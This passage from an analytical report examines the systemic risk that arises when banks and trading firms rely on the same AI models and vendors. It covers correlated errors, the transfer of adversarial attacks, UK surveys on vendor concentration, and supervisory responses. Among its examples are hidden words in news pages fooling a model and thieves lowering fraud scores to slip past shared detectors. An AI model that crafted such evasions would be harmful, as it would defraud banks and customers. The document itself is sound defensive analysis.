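They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This resembles the ten-bank example, but shared errors don't explain all of the difference. Some applicants may have been unsuitable, and all the firms used the same job description.

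*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the three models' errors vary equally, averaging their forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. The study gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so it would be fairer to compare humans and models on the same questions.

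In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors. The weaker models may also have contributed, since they can outvote the best one even if their errors are only slightly correlated.

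### Correlated errors are different from transfer

None of these experiments altered an input to fool a model, so they can't show whether attacks transfer. Two fraud detectors might miss the same 5% of ordinary frauds because those payments look normal, but a thief who lowers the amount of a different fraudulent payment could still fool only one of them.

Models that make almost no ordinary errors can also differ greatly in how well they withstand attack, as the forests and neural networks did in some of the *FRAUD-RLA* simulations. Models from the same vendor are not necessarily equally vulnerable either, since hidden words in news pages fooled O3 Pro far more often than O3.

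There is some direct evidence that attacks transfer between models. Attacks carried over between trading architectures trained on the same data, and the same false reports changed decisions by four language models from three vendors. But those experiments used researchers' own systems, and the published results are mostly averages for each model. Estimating the risk to many firms also requires knowing how many models each input fooled. An average success rate of 30% across ten models could mean that 30% of inputs fooled all ten and the rest fooled none, or that every input fooled exactly three.

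A supervisor could test whether one attack affects many institutions by sending the same altered cases to ten firms' models, along with unaltered and randomly changed cases for comparison. The FSB says direct measures of AI-driven market correlations, such as stress-test results, are not currently available.

### What supervisors know about shared suppliers

Some of the best public figures come from a series of UK surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The 2022 and 2024 figures below come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and the FSB. The latest figures come from the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

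| UK survey | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses that third parties implemented | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the top three cloud providers | | About 75% | 79% |
| Share of the top three model providers | 18% | 44% | 54% |

The trend is clear, but its size is less certain. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the respondents and questions changed between 2024 and 2026, and most of the detailed 2026 findings come from 105 firms. The 2024 survey also counted use cases and all named model providers, while the 2026 survey counted AI systems and providers of model APIs (services that let a firm's software send requests to a vendor's model).

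Three providers account for 54% of the reported relationships. If two of these relationships are picked at random, the chance that they involve the same provider is between 10% and 29%, depending on how the shares are split. Even then, the two firms may use different models from that provider, so the 54% share doesn't mean that half the industry uses the same model. But firms may share more than they report. The FSB found that some firms describe a model as internally developed if they bought it from a vendor and then modified it.

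Firms depend more on outside suppliers for important uses of AI. According to Lewis Silkin, third parties implemented 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material in 2026. The FSB reports that many smaller institutions in Switzerland rely entirely on outside providers for their AI applications.

The FSB also surveyed financial authorities in early 2025 and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents asked firms about third-party AI, but few collected information on market correlations. The FSB concluded that there was still little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affected market outcomes, but that this could change as the technology developed.

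Open-weight models can make firms less dependent on a vendor, but they could also make evasion easier. The FSB notes that firms can run these models, whose learned parameters are public, on their own computers. This protects them if a provider fails or raises its prices. If ten banks download the same model, an attacker can download it too and craft inputs with full knowledge of its weights. The banks would have to change the model substantially to remove that advantage.

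Supervisors' recent advice is mostly about managing suppliers. The FSB's draft practices of June 2026 cover supply-chain and concentration risks from third-party AI (Linklaters, *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*), but the FSB did not intend them as an international standard. It published the final version in October (PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). That month, the FCA told firms to understand their reliance on any single model (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026).

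The UK has legal powers over suppliers that are critical to many financial firms, but had not used them by April 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), a Treasury minister expected the first decisions on which suppliers to designate by the end of the year. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee said she could not understand the delay. These powers could help with outages, but supervisors would still need model tests to learn whether one supplier's customers share a weakness to altered inputs.

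### What still differs between firms

Suppose ten banks rent the same fraud model but flag payments at different thresholds, from 0.30 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. A fraudulent payment scores 0.80, so every bank flags it. If a thief's changes lower the score to 0.52, the five banks with thresholds above 0.52 accept the payment and the other five still flag it. If the changes lower it to 0.28, all ten accept it. Different thresholds therefore limit the damage from a weak attack but not from a strong one.

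In practice, the scores would differ too, because each bank would calculate the aggregated features from its own customers' histories. Differences in training data can matter as much. In the Lending Club experiment, attacks on a foundation model were much weaker when the attacker's copy had a different sample of loans. Lenders using the same base model could therefore respond differently to the same altered application.

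Separate rules and human reviews can reduce the risk even more. Suppose a shared model gives the thief a 30% chance of getting past all ten banks, but each bank has its own second check that independently stops 40% of the payments the model accepts. The chance of fooling all ten falls from 30% to 0.2%. The chance of fooling at least six falls only to 19%, so a large loss across several banks remains quite likely.

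A second check works only if it covers payments that the model accepted. If investigators at every bank see only the payments that the shared model scores highest, none of them will look at a fraud with a low score unless a separate rule raises an alert or the customer complains. Human review that depends on the same model's alerts therefore gives much less protection than the number of investigators suggests.

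People still make most of the important decisions where firms use AI agents. Lewis Silkin reports that only 2% of respondents to the 2026 survey had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned systems, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Human oversight should slow an attack on several trading firms, although a false news report may also convince the people who check the agents.

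A shared vendor can also remove differences in timing between banks. Banks that train their own models update them on different days, so an attack that stops working at one may still work at another. A vendor's update could expose all its customers to a new weakness on the same day. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record that members of an industry group raised contagion from model updates as a risk. A shared vendor can also help defenders, because if it discovers an attack at one bank, it can fix the model for all of them.

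### Is there a documented case?

The FSB's 2025 report describes no case in which one altered input fooled several institutions' models. Apruzzese's search of the AI Incident Database also found no real incident involving adversarial examples. The card testing that Visa reports can affect many banks at once, but it doesn't require fooling a fraud model.

ChatGPT outages offer the closest thing to a natural experiment. A 2024 working paper cited by the FSB linked these outages to changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough traders use ChatGPT for an outage to have a measurable effect on the market. It doesn't show that the tool leads them to make the same mistakes, or that an attacker could cause such mistakes.

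The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has happened, because each bank sees only its own losses and would probably not recognise the method. To find a common attack, banks would have to pool their records of missed frauds, note which vendor's model scored each payment, and check whether the same pattern got past that model at several banks within a few days. The FSB suggests that authorities count AI-related attacks on the financial sector and incidents at third-party AI providers, but those counts would help only if the banks had recognised the attacks.
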